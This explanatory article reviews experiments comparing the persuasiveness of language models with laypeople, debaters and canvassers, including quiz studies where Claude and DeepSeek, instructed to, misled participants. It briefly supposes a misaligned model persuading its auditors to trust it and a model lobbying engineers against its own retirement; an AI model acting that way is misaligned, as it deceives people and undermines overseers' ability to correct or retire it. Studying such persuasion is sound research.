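# How persuasive language models are compared with people, and whether they can sway elections and their own developers

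## How persuasion by a language model is measured

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further for conversation. Since 2023 researchers have been testing whether such models are better than people at changing minds. By 2026 the leading models were more persuasive than debating champions and professional canvassers in typed conversation, though observers disagree about whether they have a comparable effect outside experiments.

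Elections, fundraising drives and fights over legislation often go to whichever side persuades better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe what might follow if a machine became the best persuader available. Victory could depend more on access to the strongest models than on the strength of the case, and swindlers and propagandists would no longer need large staffs. They also worry that a model whose aims differ from those of its makers might persuade the people auditing it to trust it. How seriously to take these concerns depends partly on how persuasive a conversation with a model is compared with a conversation with a person, which researchers can measure.

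### Persuasion, manipulation and lobbying

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication that the person is free to reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which influences them without doing so.

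Other writers use the words differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This includes rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade someone's decision-making. It does not include coercion, such as a threat of violence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that some authors reserve "persuasion" for the rational kind.

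Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. It is also unclear how to classify a persuader who picks only the true facts that suit the case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that "bypassing rationality" works poorly as a test of manipulation because it is both too narrow and too broad. It can miss guilt-tripping someone into a donation, which looks like a plain case of manipulation. It can also include messages that trigger sensible mental shortcuts, such as trusting a familiar name, which skip conscious deliberation but do not necessarily manipulate anyone.

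A change in someone's opinion does not show how it came about. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two things separately across nine studies with 10,101 participants: how often Google's model Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues, and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They used the frequency of cues as a proxy for the wrong done by the attempt itself, even when it fails, and the amount of change as a proxy for the harm that may follow when it succeeds. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. Most persuasion experiments measure only the change, so a large effect could come from honest argument or from trickery.

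A developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its computing power, release and retirement. Lobbying a developer means trying to persuade it about one of these decisions, whether the model does so or others do so on its behalf. For example, a model might argue with engineers against its own retirement, or users might petition the company to keep a favourite model in service. AI companies also lobby governments about laws, but this involves people trying to persuade other people, so it isn't evidence of how persuasive a model is.

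### From audience votes to randomised conversations

In 2012 IBM began Project Debater, an early attempt to set a machine against skilled persuaders. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a collection of separate components, whereas today's chatbots rely on one large model. One component searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, another drew on a stock of general arguments that people had written or edited, and others matched rebuttals to what the opponent said and assembled the material into a speech. In February 2019 the system debated Harish Natarajan, a former European universities champion, on whether to subsidise preschool. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes would win.

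This measure favours the side that starts with less support. Before the debate, 79% of the audience already favoured subsidies and 13% opposed them, so Project Debater, which argued in favour, could win over at most 21% of the room, while Natarajan could win over 87%. Large impartial audiences are also hard to assemble repeatedly. For a broader test, the IBM team had crowd workers score opening speeches on 78 motions without telling them where each speech came from. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system, including the early language model GPT-2, but significantly lower than human experts. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim said the system remained "somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters.

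The standard design now measures persuasion directly, by how much people's views change, because a good mark for a speech is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Participants, usually people paid by an online survey platform, read a statement such as a policy proposal and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them to a conversation with a model instructed to argue for the statement, a conversation with a human given the same task, or an active control, which is a similar conversation on an unrelated, neutral subject. The two parties type to each other for several minutes, and the participant rates the statement again. The party trying to change the other's mind is called the persuader, and the other party is the persuadee. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues on political attitudes, each rating was the average of three questions,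 conversations lasted between two and ten exchanges, and persuadees were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

Random assignment does the essential work here. It makes the groups alike on average before anyone has typed a word, which the audience at the IBM debate could not offer, and so a later difference between groups reflects the partner they met. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

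| Group | Agreement before | Agreement after | Rise | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a model | 50 | 62 | 12 | 9 pp |
| Talked to a human persuader | 50 | 58 | 8 | 5 pp |
| Active control | 50 | 53 | 3 | none, by definition |

The control group rose by 3 points although nobody tried to persuade it. One possible reason is that people reconsider a question when they are asked it twice. Subtracting this drift gives a persuasive effect of 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points (pp) for the model and 8 − 3 = 5 pp for the humans. The model's lead over the humans is 4 pp regardless of the control group's result, because the 3 points cancel out. Published analyses usually refine this calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, fit a statistical model that predicts the second rating from the first rating, the issue and the group. The statistical model also accounts for differences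 in skill between persuaders and for persuadees who take part more than once.

An effect of 9 pp is an average, so everyone might have moved 9 points, or one person in ten might have moved 90. It does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

Effects from different studies can be compared only if the studies used comparable control groups. The control group in Akbulut and colleagues' study turned over information cards that favoured one side instead of having a neutral chat, so the reported effect is how much more persuasive the model was than one-sided reading. If such cards had raised agreement by 5 points in the example above, the model's 12-point rise would have given an effect of 7 pp instead of 9.

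Three statistical terms recur in these studies. Preregistration means that researchers publicly file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which stops them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. It can cover only part of a project. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four experiments of 2026 but not the later survey that checked whether the effects had lasted. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from studying a sample; if researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. A result of 9 pp with an interval from 7 to 11 is fairly precise, but with an interval from −2 to 20, the conversation may have had no effect. Hedges' g divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of their scores, with a small correction for small samples, so that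 studies with different rating scales can be pooled. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the 9 pp result would give a g of about 0.3.

### Messages, conversations and actions

Some experiments give people a single written message to read, and others give them a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same models. Some British participants read a 200-word persuasive message by a model, and others discussed the issue with it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.60 points for its successor GPT-4.5, or 41% and 52% more. Part of that gain may come from longer exposure, since the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could contain far more text than the message. Either way, a finding about leaflets or posts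 written by a model does not carry over to a chatbot.

The measured effect also depends on when participants are asked. A rating taken a minute after a conversation might reflect politeness, or a guess at what the researchers hoped to hear. When the same team contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Politeness alone can't easily explain the part that lasted, but more than half of the effect had disappeared.

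Researchers can also measure behaviour, because people may agree with a cause without doing anything for it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models argue for real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. In their first study, people who had talked with a persuading model were 12.8 pp more likely to sign. This figure is a difference in the share of people who acted, whereas pp in attitude studies are points on a scale of agreement.

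The same researchers checked whether the versions of the conversation that shifted opinion most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero, though with so few data points the studies could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, a model's effect on attitudes, which is what most of the research has measured, is not a safe guide to its effect on behaviour.

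### What "superhuman" can mean

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, in which Altman did not specify which humans he was comparing AI with.

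In the weakest sense, a superhuman persuader is better than the average person, and an experiment with randomly recruited members of the public can test that for a given task. A stricter definition requires the model to beat the best experts researchers can recruit. The strictest requires it to be more persuasive than any human could be, which no contest against a particular set of opponents can establish on its own. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses a finer scale that runs from the median person through the median professional to peak human ability, with "genuinely superhuman" above that. Its examples of peak ability include Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. An online experiment is unlikely to recruit anyone that persuasive.

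In the 2026 comparison with experts, the models were on average more persuasive than both the debaters, who included four world champions, and the professional fundraising canvassers. This result covers only the experts tested, in typed conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that the models' advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The results don't show whether a model could move people further than any human could. Altman's prediction therefore looks well supported if "superhuman" means better than skilled people at a defined written task, but untested if it means more than that.

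By October 2025, Sam Altman's concern had shifted to unintended persuasion. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried about a world in which everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something" with no intention behind it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. The standard experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it compares a model instructed to persuade with a model chatting about a neutral subject, while Altman's case involves many conversations and no instructions.

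## Experiments against ordinary people, and the attempt to pool them

Most comparisons between 2023 and 2025 tested language models against members of the public. The models were generally about as persuasive as people, and in a few experiments they were clearly more persuasive. An attempt to average the results found almost no difference overall, but it combined very different models and tasks.

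### Written arguments

In the first comparisons, people read a single message, and the model was GPT-3, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) summarise several of these studies in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. Bai and colleagues found GPT-3's messages about as persuasive as human ones on several policy issues, and Palmer and Spirling found much the same on partisan questions in the United States. Karinshak and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages to human-written ones. Goldstein and colleagues compared GPT-3's messages with existing propaganda written by people and found them nearly as persuasive.

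In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring model persuasiveness*, a broader test of five of its own Claude models. Esin Durmus and colleagues chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words in its favour, knowing that the most persuasive author would receive a bonus. The models wrote arguments of the same length. Other participants then rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. The study involved 3,832 people in all.

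The human arguments moved readers most on average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, by convention less than 5% of the time. The result is consistent with the two being equally persuasive, but also with a modest human lead or a small lead for the model. Among both the small models and the large ones, each new generation was more persuasive than the last.

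Each model's score was an average over four prompts. One asked for logical reasoning, one for the techniques of an expert persuasive writer and one for a case that would win over a sceptic. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources, and it produced the most persuasive arguments overall. The average score therefore understates how persuasive a model can be when it is allowed to fabricate. Anthropic acknowledges that the human writers had no particular training in persuasion. Most readers moved by one point or not at all.

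To check for careless answers, the researchers also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Hardly anyone changed their rating. This check is weaker than an active control, because people's ratings of an unfamiliar policy might still change for reasons other than the argument. Any such change cancels out when models are compared with humans.

### Live debates and the 64% figure

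In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with people in live debates instead of essays. They recruited 900 people in the United States and randomly paired each with another participant or with GPT-4. The software gave the two sides opposite positions on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each side typed an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion in a debate that lasted about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

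In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4's prompt included an instruction to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. The experiment had 600 debates, spread evenly over 30 topics.

The researchers expressed their results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An 81% rise in the odds means a smaller percentage rise in the chance. For example, if 20% of people who debated a human would end up above some point on the agreement scale, the odds are 0.25. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.453, or a chance of about 31%. The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human who had no personal data. Its last column converts each change in odds into the share of unequal pairs that the opponent would win.

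| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval | Share of unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data had a statistically significant lead over the ordinary human opponent. The 64% comes from its odds of 1.812 to 1, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 0.644. If participants who debated GPT-4 were paired with participants who debated a human, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in 64% of the pairs that weren't tied. Many pairs will be tied on a five-point scale. If 40 of 100 were, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 of the other 60, and the human in about 21. The interval around the odds means that GPT-4's true share of the untied pairs could plausibly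 be anywhere from 56% to 72%.

Much of the coverage left out this condition. The publisher's press release said GPT-4 beat humans 64% of the time in debates, without mentioning ties. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reproduces the release and also wrongly summarises the result as GPT-4 being 64% more persuasive. The condition is also missing from later scholarship, including *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*.

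In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further towards its side than a human opponent did, on the scale of 1 to 5. This is a lead over humans, not a persuasive effect in the sense used so far, because there was no control group without a debate. Participants were also arguing back, and against every other kind of opponent they tended to finish closer to the position they had been told to defend, perhaps because people partly convince themselves when they make a case. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from weakening that tendency.

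The lay opponents had only a few minutes per stage, and many had to defend a view they did not hold. To check whether the second handicap mattered, Salvi and colleagues kept only the opponents who agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 with personal data still led, though so few debates remained that the interval ran from +6% to +367%. GPT-4 was also constrained, because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage, and the humans wrote more.

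Testing whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with the data directly to GPT-4 without it. Many readers took the experiment as proof that the data made the difference. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, working from the 2024 version, inferred that personalisation was crucial because GPT-4 with the data beat humans, while GPT-4 without it did not significantly beat them. Those results don't establish this, because one result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and another just outside it without the two differing significantly from each other.

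The 2025 article reported that comparison as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) disclosed a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The researchers now say this comparison cannot show that personalisation added anything. GPT-4's lead over humans when it had the data is unaffected, but the reason for it is again uncertain.

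### A quiz with bonuses for both sides

Volunteers paid a flat fee may not try very hard to persuade a stranger, so Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered bonuses in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They assigned 1,242 people in the United States to either take a ten-question quiz or act as persuaders. Quiz takers answered alone or while chatting with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Everyone received £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders received another £10.

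Each question had two possible answers, and the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong one. Some questions were trivia. Others paired a true answer with an invented one. For example, quiz takers had to choose whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" were the civilisation that lacked a written language. A third set was about events two weeks ahead, such as whether New York would be warmer than it was that day. Nobody could look up those answers, and persuaders received recent trends instead.

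Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader wanted 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. The lead of 7.6 percentage points has an interval from 4.7 to 10.6. These shares overstate the persuasion involved, because people often choose the right answer without any help. Comparing accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone removes this problem:

| What the persuader argued for | Accuracy alone | With a human persuader | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
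|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| The wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. Claude's safety training did not stop it from misleading people, although more than half of its attempts failed.

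Schoenegger and colleagues repeated the analysis without 12 questions that over 90% of people answered correctly on their own. Claude's lead when arguing for wrong answers stayed near 10 points, but its lead when arguing for right ones shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. People who score 70% alone can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70, so the quiz leaves more room to mislead them than to help them, and the result does not show that Claude is especially good at deception.

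The claim that Claude changed people's earnings follows from these accuracy figures. Only the top scorers received a bonus, so each right answer improved a person's chance of winning £10. But every quiz mixed honest and dishonest advice, and nobody was paid for the honest part alone. With equal numbers of each, the two effects would nearly cancel. Accuracy would average 68.8% with Claude and 70.2% with a human, and people working alone also averaged 70.2%. Real losses would depend on how often a persuader misleads and how much is at stake in each answer.

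The researchers revised the paper in 2026, changed its title to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, and narrowed its claims. The 2025 version concluded that AI was already more persuasive than humans who had real money at stake. The revision says that some leading models can be more persuasive than those humans under some conditions.

One reason for the change was a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The experiment added questions about conspiracy theories and personal finance. DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than paid humans when arguing for wrong answers, and about as persuasive when arguing for right ones. Compared with people working alone, it raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones.

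Claude's lead over the humans also shrank by about a point with each question, from about 13 points on the first to about 4 by the tenth. In the revised analysis, the decline came from questions where the model argued for a wrong answer. People who had already resisted one misleading argument from the model became much less likely to follow it afterwards, but resisting a human had no such effect. About 91% of Claude's quiz takers realised that they were talking to an AI, so they may have been judging it as one adviser, by its record. That record was unusually bad because the design made the model argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A chatbot that misled people only occasionally might keep their trust for longer.

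### What an average of seven studies can show

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched five databases for papers available by 22 May 2025 that directly compared language models with humans. The search found 112 distinct records. Seven studies met the criteria, and they supplied 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. The meta-analysis includes the GPT-4 debates and the first Claude quiz but not Anthropic's test of written arguments.

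The average was a Hedges' g of 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093 and a p-value of 0.53. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a lead of 0.6 points for the models. A g of zero would mean that models and humans were equally persuasive, not that the models failed to persuade anyone.

An average near zero can come from studies that all found a tie, or from large leads in opposite directions. Two equally precise studies with a g of +0.3 and −0.3 would average zero, even though models and humans were not equally persuasive in either. The statistic I² helps tell these cases apart by estimating how much of the variation between results exceeds what sampling error would produce. Hölbling and colleagues found an I² of 76%, so the true lead probably varied across the 12 estimates. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular model would do on a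 particular task.

The researchers then tested whether model family, format and topic explained why the results differed between studies. None had a significant effect on its own, but together they accounted for about 82% of the variation. In this combined analysis, models did better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages, and on health than on politics. GPT-4 also did better relative to humans than Claude did.

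The trouble is that the analysis estimates six numbers from seven studies. One is a baseline for GPT-4 in a conversation about health, and the other five are adjustments for a different format, topic or model. Besides the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz, the pool contains the GPT-3 work of Bai, Goldstein and Karinshak and their colleagues, political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by Chen and colleagues, and a comparison of health stories by Chu and Liu. Adding up the published numbers gives the lead over humans that the combined analysis predicts for each study:

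| Study | Model | Format | Topic | Predicted lead over humans (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Other | −0.07 |
| Political conversations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Politics | −0.02 |
| Debates | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | +0.22 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Single message | Health | −0.05 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Single message | Other | −0.10 |
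| Vaccination messages | GPT-3 | Single message | Health | +0.17 |
| Policy messages | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single message | Politics | −0.05 |
| No study | GPT-4 | Conversation | Health | +0.44 |

No two studies share the same combination of model, format and topic, so the effect of any other difference between studies, such as the skill of the human writers, could be mistaken for an effect of model, format or topic. For example, the analysis implies that GPT-3 did better against humans than the newer GPT-4. The only direct comparison behind this is between GPT-3's vaccination messages and GPT-4's health stories, and the gap could just as well reflect a difference between arguments and stories. The largest predicted lead, in the bottom row, is for a combination that none of the seven studies tested.

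A high percentage is also easy to reach with so few studies. In an ordinary regression on seven data points, five columns of random numbers would account for 83% of the variation on average. The comparison is rough, because the meta-analysis calculates its percentage differently and uses 12 estimates, five of which are second results from the same studies. Still, 82% is weak evidence that model, format and topic are the true causes. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined analysis may be overfitted, meaning that it may fit the quirks of these few studies and fail to predict the results of the next one.

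The combined analysis predicts a slight human lead on the quiz (g = −0.07), but Schoenegger and colleagues reported that Claude led by 7.6 points with a standard deviation of about 20, which is a g of about +0.38. That gap of 0.45 is about six times the study's sampling error, which is hard to reconcile with how little variation the analysis leaves unexplained. The meta-analysis may therefore have used a different figure for the quiz from the one implied by the quiz study's main results. Correcting one of 12 estimates by 0.45 would raise a simple average by only about 0.04, so the overall finding of near-equality would hold, but the explanation of why studies differ might not.

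The pool has other weaknesses that more studies of the same kind would not fix. Karinshak and colleagues measured how persuasive readers thought the vaccination messages were, not how much the messages changed their opinions. Five of the 12 estimates concern GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none concerns a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average therefore covers a mix of models that was already dated in May 2025, so we can't use it to judge how the stronger models of 2026 compare with people.

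## Experiments against debaters and professional canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against debaters and professional canvassers in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. On average, the models were more persuasive than every group of humans. Much of the commentary is about the paper's first version, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which came out in June 2026. The revision, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports a larger lead for the model in fundraising and adds a follow-up survey from September 2026, by which time most of the effect had gone.

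### How the conversations worked

Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Persuadees came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and earned about £12 an hour. Each rated one of ten statements about British policy, for example that the UK should ban social media for under-16s, raise the state pension age, or back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. The statements also included a drawback of each policy. For the higher pension age, the drawback was that more people in demanding jobs would have to work into their late 60s.

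Software then randomly assigned each persuadee to a model, a human persuader or the active control, which was a chat with GPT-4o about something other than politics. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns, and persuadees could leave after the second turn.

The experiments tested six models in total: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In *Import AI 462*, Clark names the two Claude models as the strongest persuaders. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the consistently best performer.

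In the attitude experiments, the researchers told every model to persuade by supplying information, because that strategy had worked best in earlier research. The humans had to find their own strategy, and nobody told them how persuasive they had been until some of them received coaching.

The researchers did not ask persuadees to guess whether their partner was human, since most took part several times and the question might have affected later conversations. Many of them could probably tell anyway, because the models replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

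### The human opponents

The researchers began with 132 members of the public, chosen to be representative of the UK. These laypeople earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the most persuasive tenth, and had no time to prepare. Their results allow comparison with earlier studies, most of which used similar opponents.

The team also held a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks to find out whether some members of the public are much more persuasive than others. They borrowed the idea from forecasting tournaments, which have identified "superforecasters" who reliably predict events better than their peers. The persuasion tournament began with 1,154 people, who held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of persuadees. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to face the models, and 87 took part.

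The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and had competed for almost nine years on average. Eleven were continental champions, in addition to the four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy statements they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else, including the models, had to use the same ones. The experimenters also paid the debaters to research the issues beforehand.

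The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with potential supporters over their careers. They received the highest hourly pay but had no practice conversations in the typed format.

In every group except the random laypeople, the four most persuasive people won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, worth £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the models, so someone half as persuasive would receive £7.50. The debaters averaged about £8.50 per conversation, or £159 each in total.

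| Human group | People | Hourly pay | Preparation | Humans' effect | Models' lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
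| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The last two columns add up to the models' effect, about 12.9 pp in each row. The debaters achieved roughly two-thirds of that, and the random laypeople a little over a third.

The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, who were ordinary people with a talent for the task and about three hours of practice. Long experience may help less when canvassers have to type, or the lack of practice may have held them back. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the groups differed in pay, notice and practice as well as in skill. The comparison between humans and models is more reliable, because persuadees were randomly assigned to a model or a human.

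The models also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The researchers divided the people being persuaded in 14 ways, by characteristics such as demographics and politics, which produced 49 overlapping subgroups. The models had a statistically significant lead in 46 of them.

The models' lead was larger among people who began by disagreeing, at 8.7 points for those at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, since someone who starts at 85 can rise by at most 15 points, whoever is arguing. The lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4).

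### Whether any individual kept up

An average can hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the debater and coaching experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, which was below the models' average of 13.9 pp in those experiments.

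However, the method makes it hard to identify an outstanding individual. Random laypeople held only about eight conversations each, so anyone could look exceptional after a run of easily persuaded partners. To guard against this, the researchers used a statistical technique that pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average. The pull was strong, and the best individual estimate, 9.9 pp, was barely above the 9.7 pp average for coached debaters.

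They then repeated the analysis without the pull. Three of the 318 estimates were now far enough above the models' average to pass a 5% significance test. The researchers point out that chance alone would produce about 16 such results, but this assumes that every human was truly as persuasive as the models. Most were clearly weaker, so chance should produce fewer than 16, and the comparison cannot rule out that one or two of the three really did match the models. But it is very unlikely, given this result, that a sizeable share of these people did.

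The researchers also estimated a probability below 0.1% that a new person drawn from any of these groups would be more persuasive than the models. The calculation assumes that skill within a group follows a bell curve, and it relies on persuaders within a group differing very little. The researchers detected no difference in skill among the debaters, so they used a typical spread from the other groups, 0.7 points. The estimate is reasonable for another debater of similar standing, but much less informative about a rare talent who doesn't fit the curve.

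### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by studying programs that beat them. To test whether the same would happen with persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the 56 debaters and gave them a coaching tool.

The tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had followed. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far the other person's view had moved. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then tried again on the same issues, for the same prizes. Over both experiments, they had about six weeks' notice and 16 hours of paid preparation.

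After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 pp, the highest of any human group, but this was only 1.0 point above their own earlier performance, and the interval of −0.5 to 2.5 included no improvement. The study also had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so even a real gain might have come from practice.

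After coaching, the models' lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 (interval 2.5 to 5.7), so the models were still clearly ahead. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the models in the same experiment, while the table uses the models' average over all three attitude experiments. The debaters' one-point gain accounts for about half of the drop, and the rest appears to come from the models doing slightly worse the second time.

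The debaters were as persuasive as a model only when the researchers slowed the model to human typing speed and limited it to messages of human length. Without these limits, the models were 4.1 points more persuasive than the coached debaters, who were 5.0 points more persuasive than random laypeople.

The experiment shows that a short, eight-hour course does not close the gap, but it does not show what effect years of practice against models would have.

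### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations. They needed a separate test because the same team had found, in its work on petitions, that the conversations that change opinions most do not necessarily produce the most action.

The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers took part and were paid £140 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues count 295 human persuaders in the whole project, 275 of them in the debater and coaching experiments. That leaves only 20 different canvassers across the attitude and donation experiments, so nearly all of the 18 must have taken part in both. The results for professionals depend on this small group.

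The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This strategy had worked well in their petition research. After a conversation of about ten minutes, the people being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The model's group had 1,528 people and the canvassers' group had 1,019. A control group of 341 talked about something unrelated to politics.

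Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. Each point is worth a penny per person, so the model brought in about 21p more per person than the control conversation, and the canvassers about 7p more. The model's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

On these figures the model was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. In the June version the ratio was "nearly 3x", and Clark, writing about that version, quotes a lead of 10.8 points. Both ratios are uncertain because the control group was small, so the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. If the lead stayed at 14.7 points, the model would be almost 11 times as effective at the low end of that range and a little over twice as effective at the high end. The estimate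 of the lead is much more precise because it compares two large groups directly.

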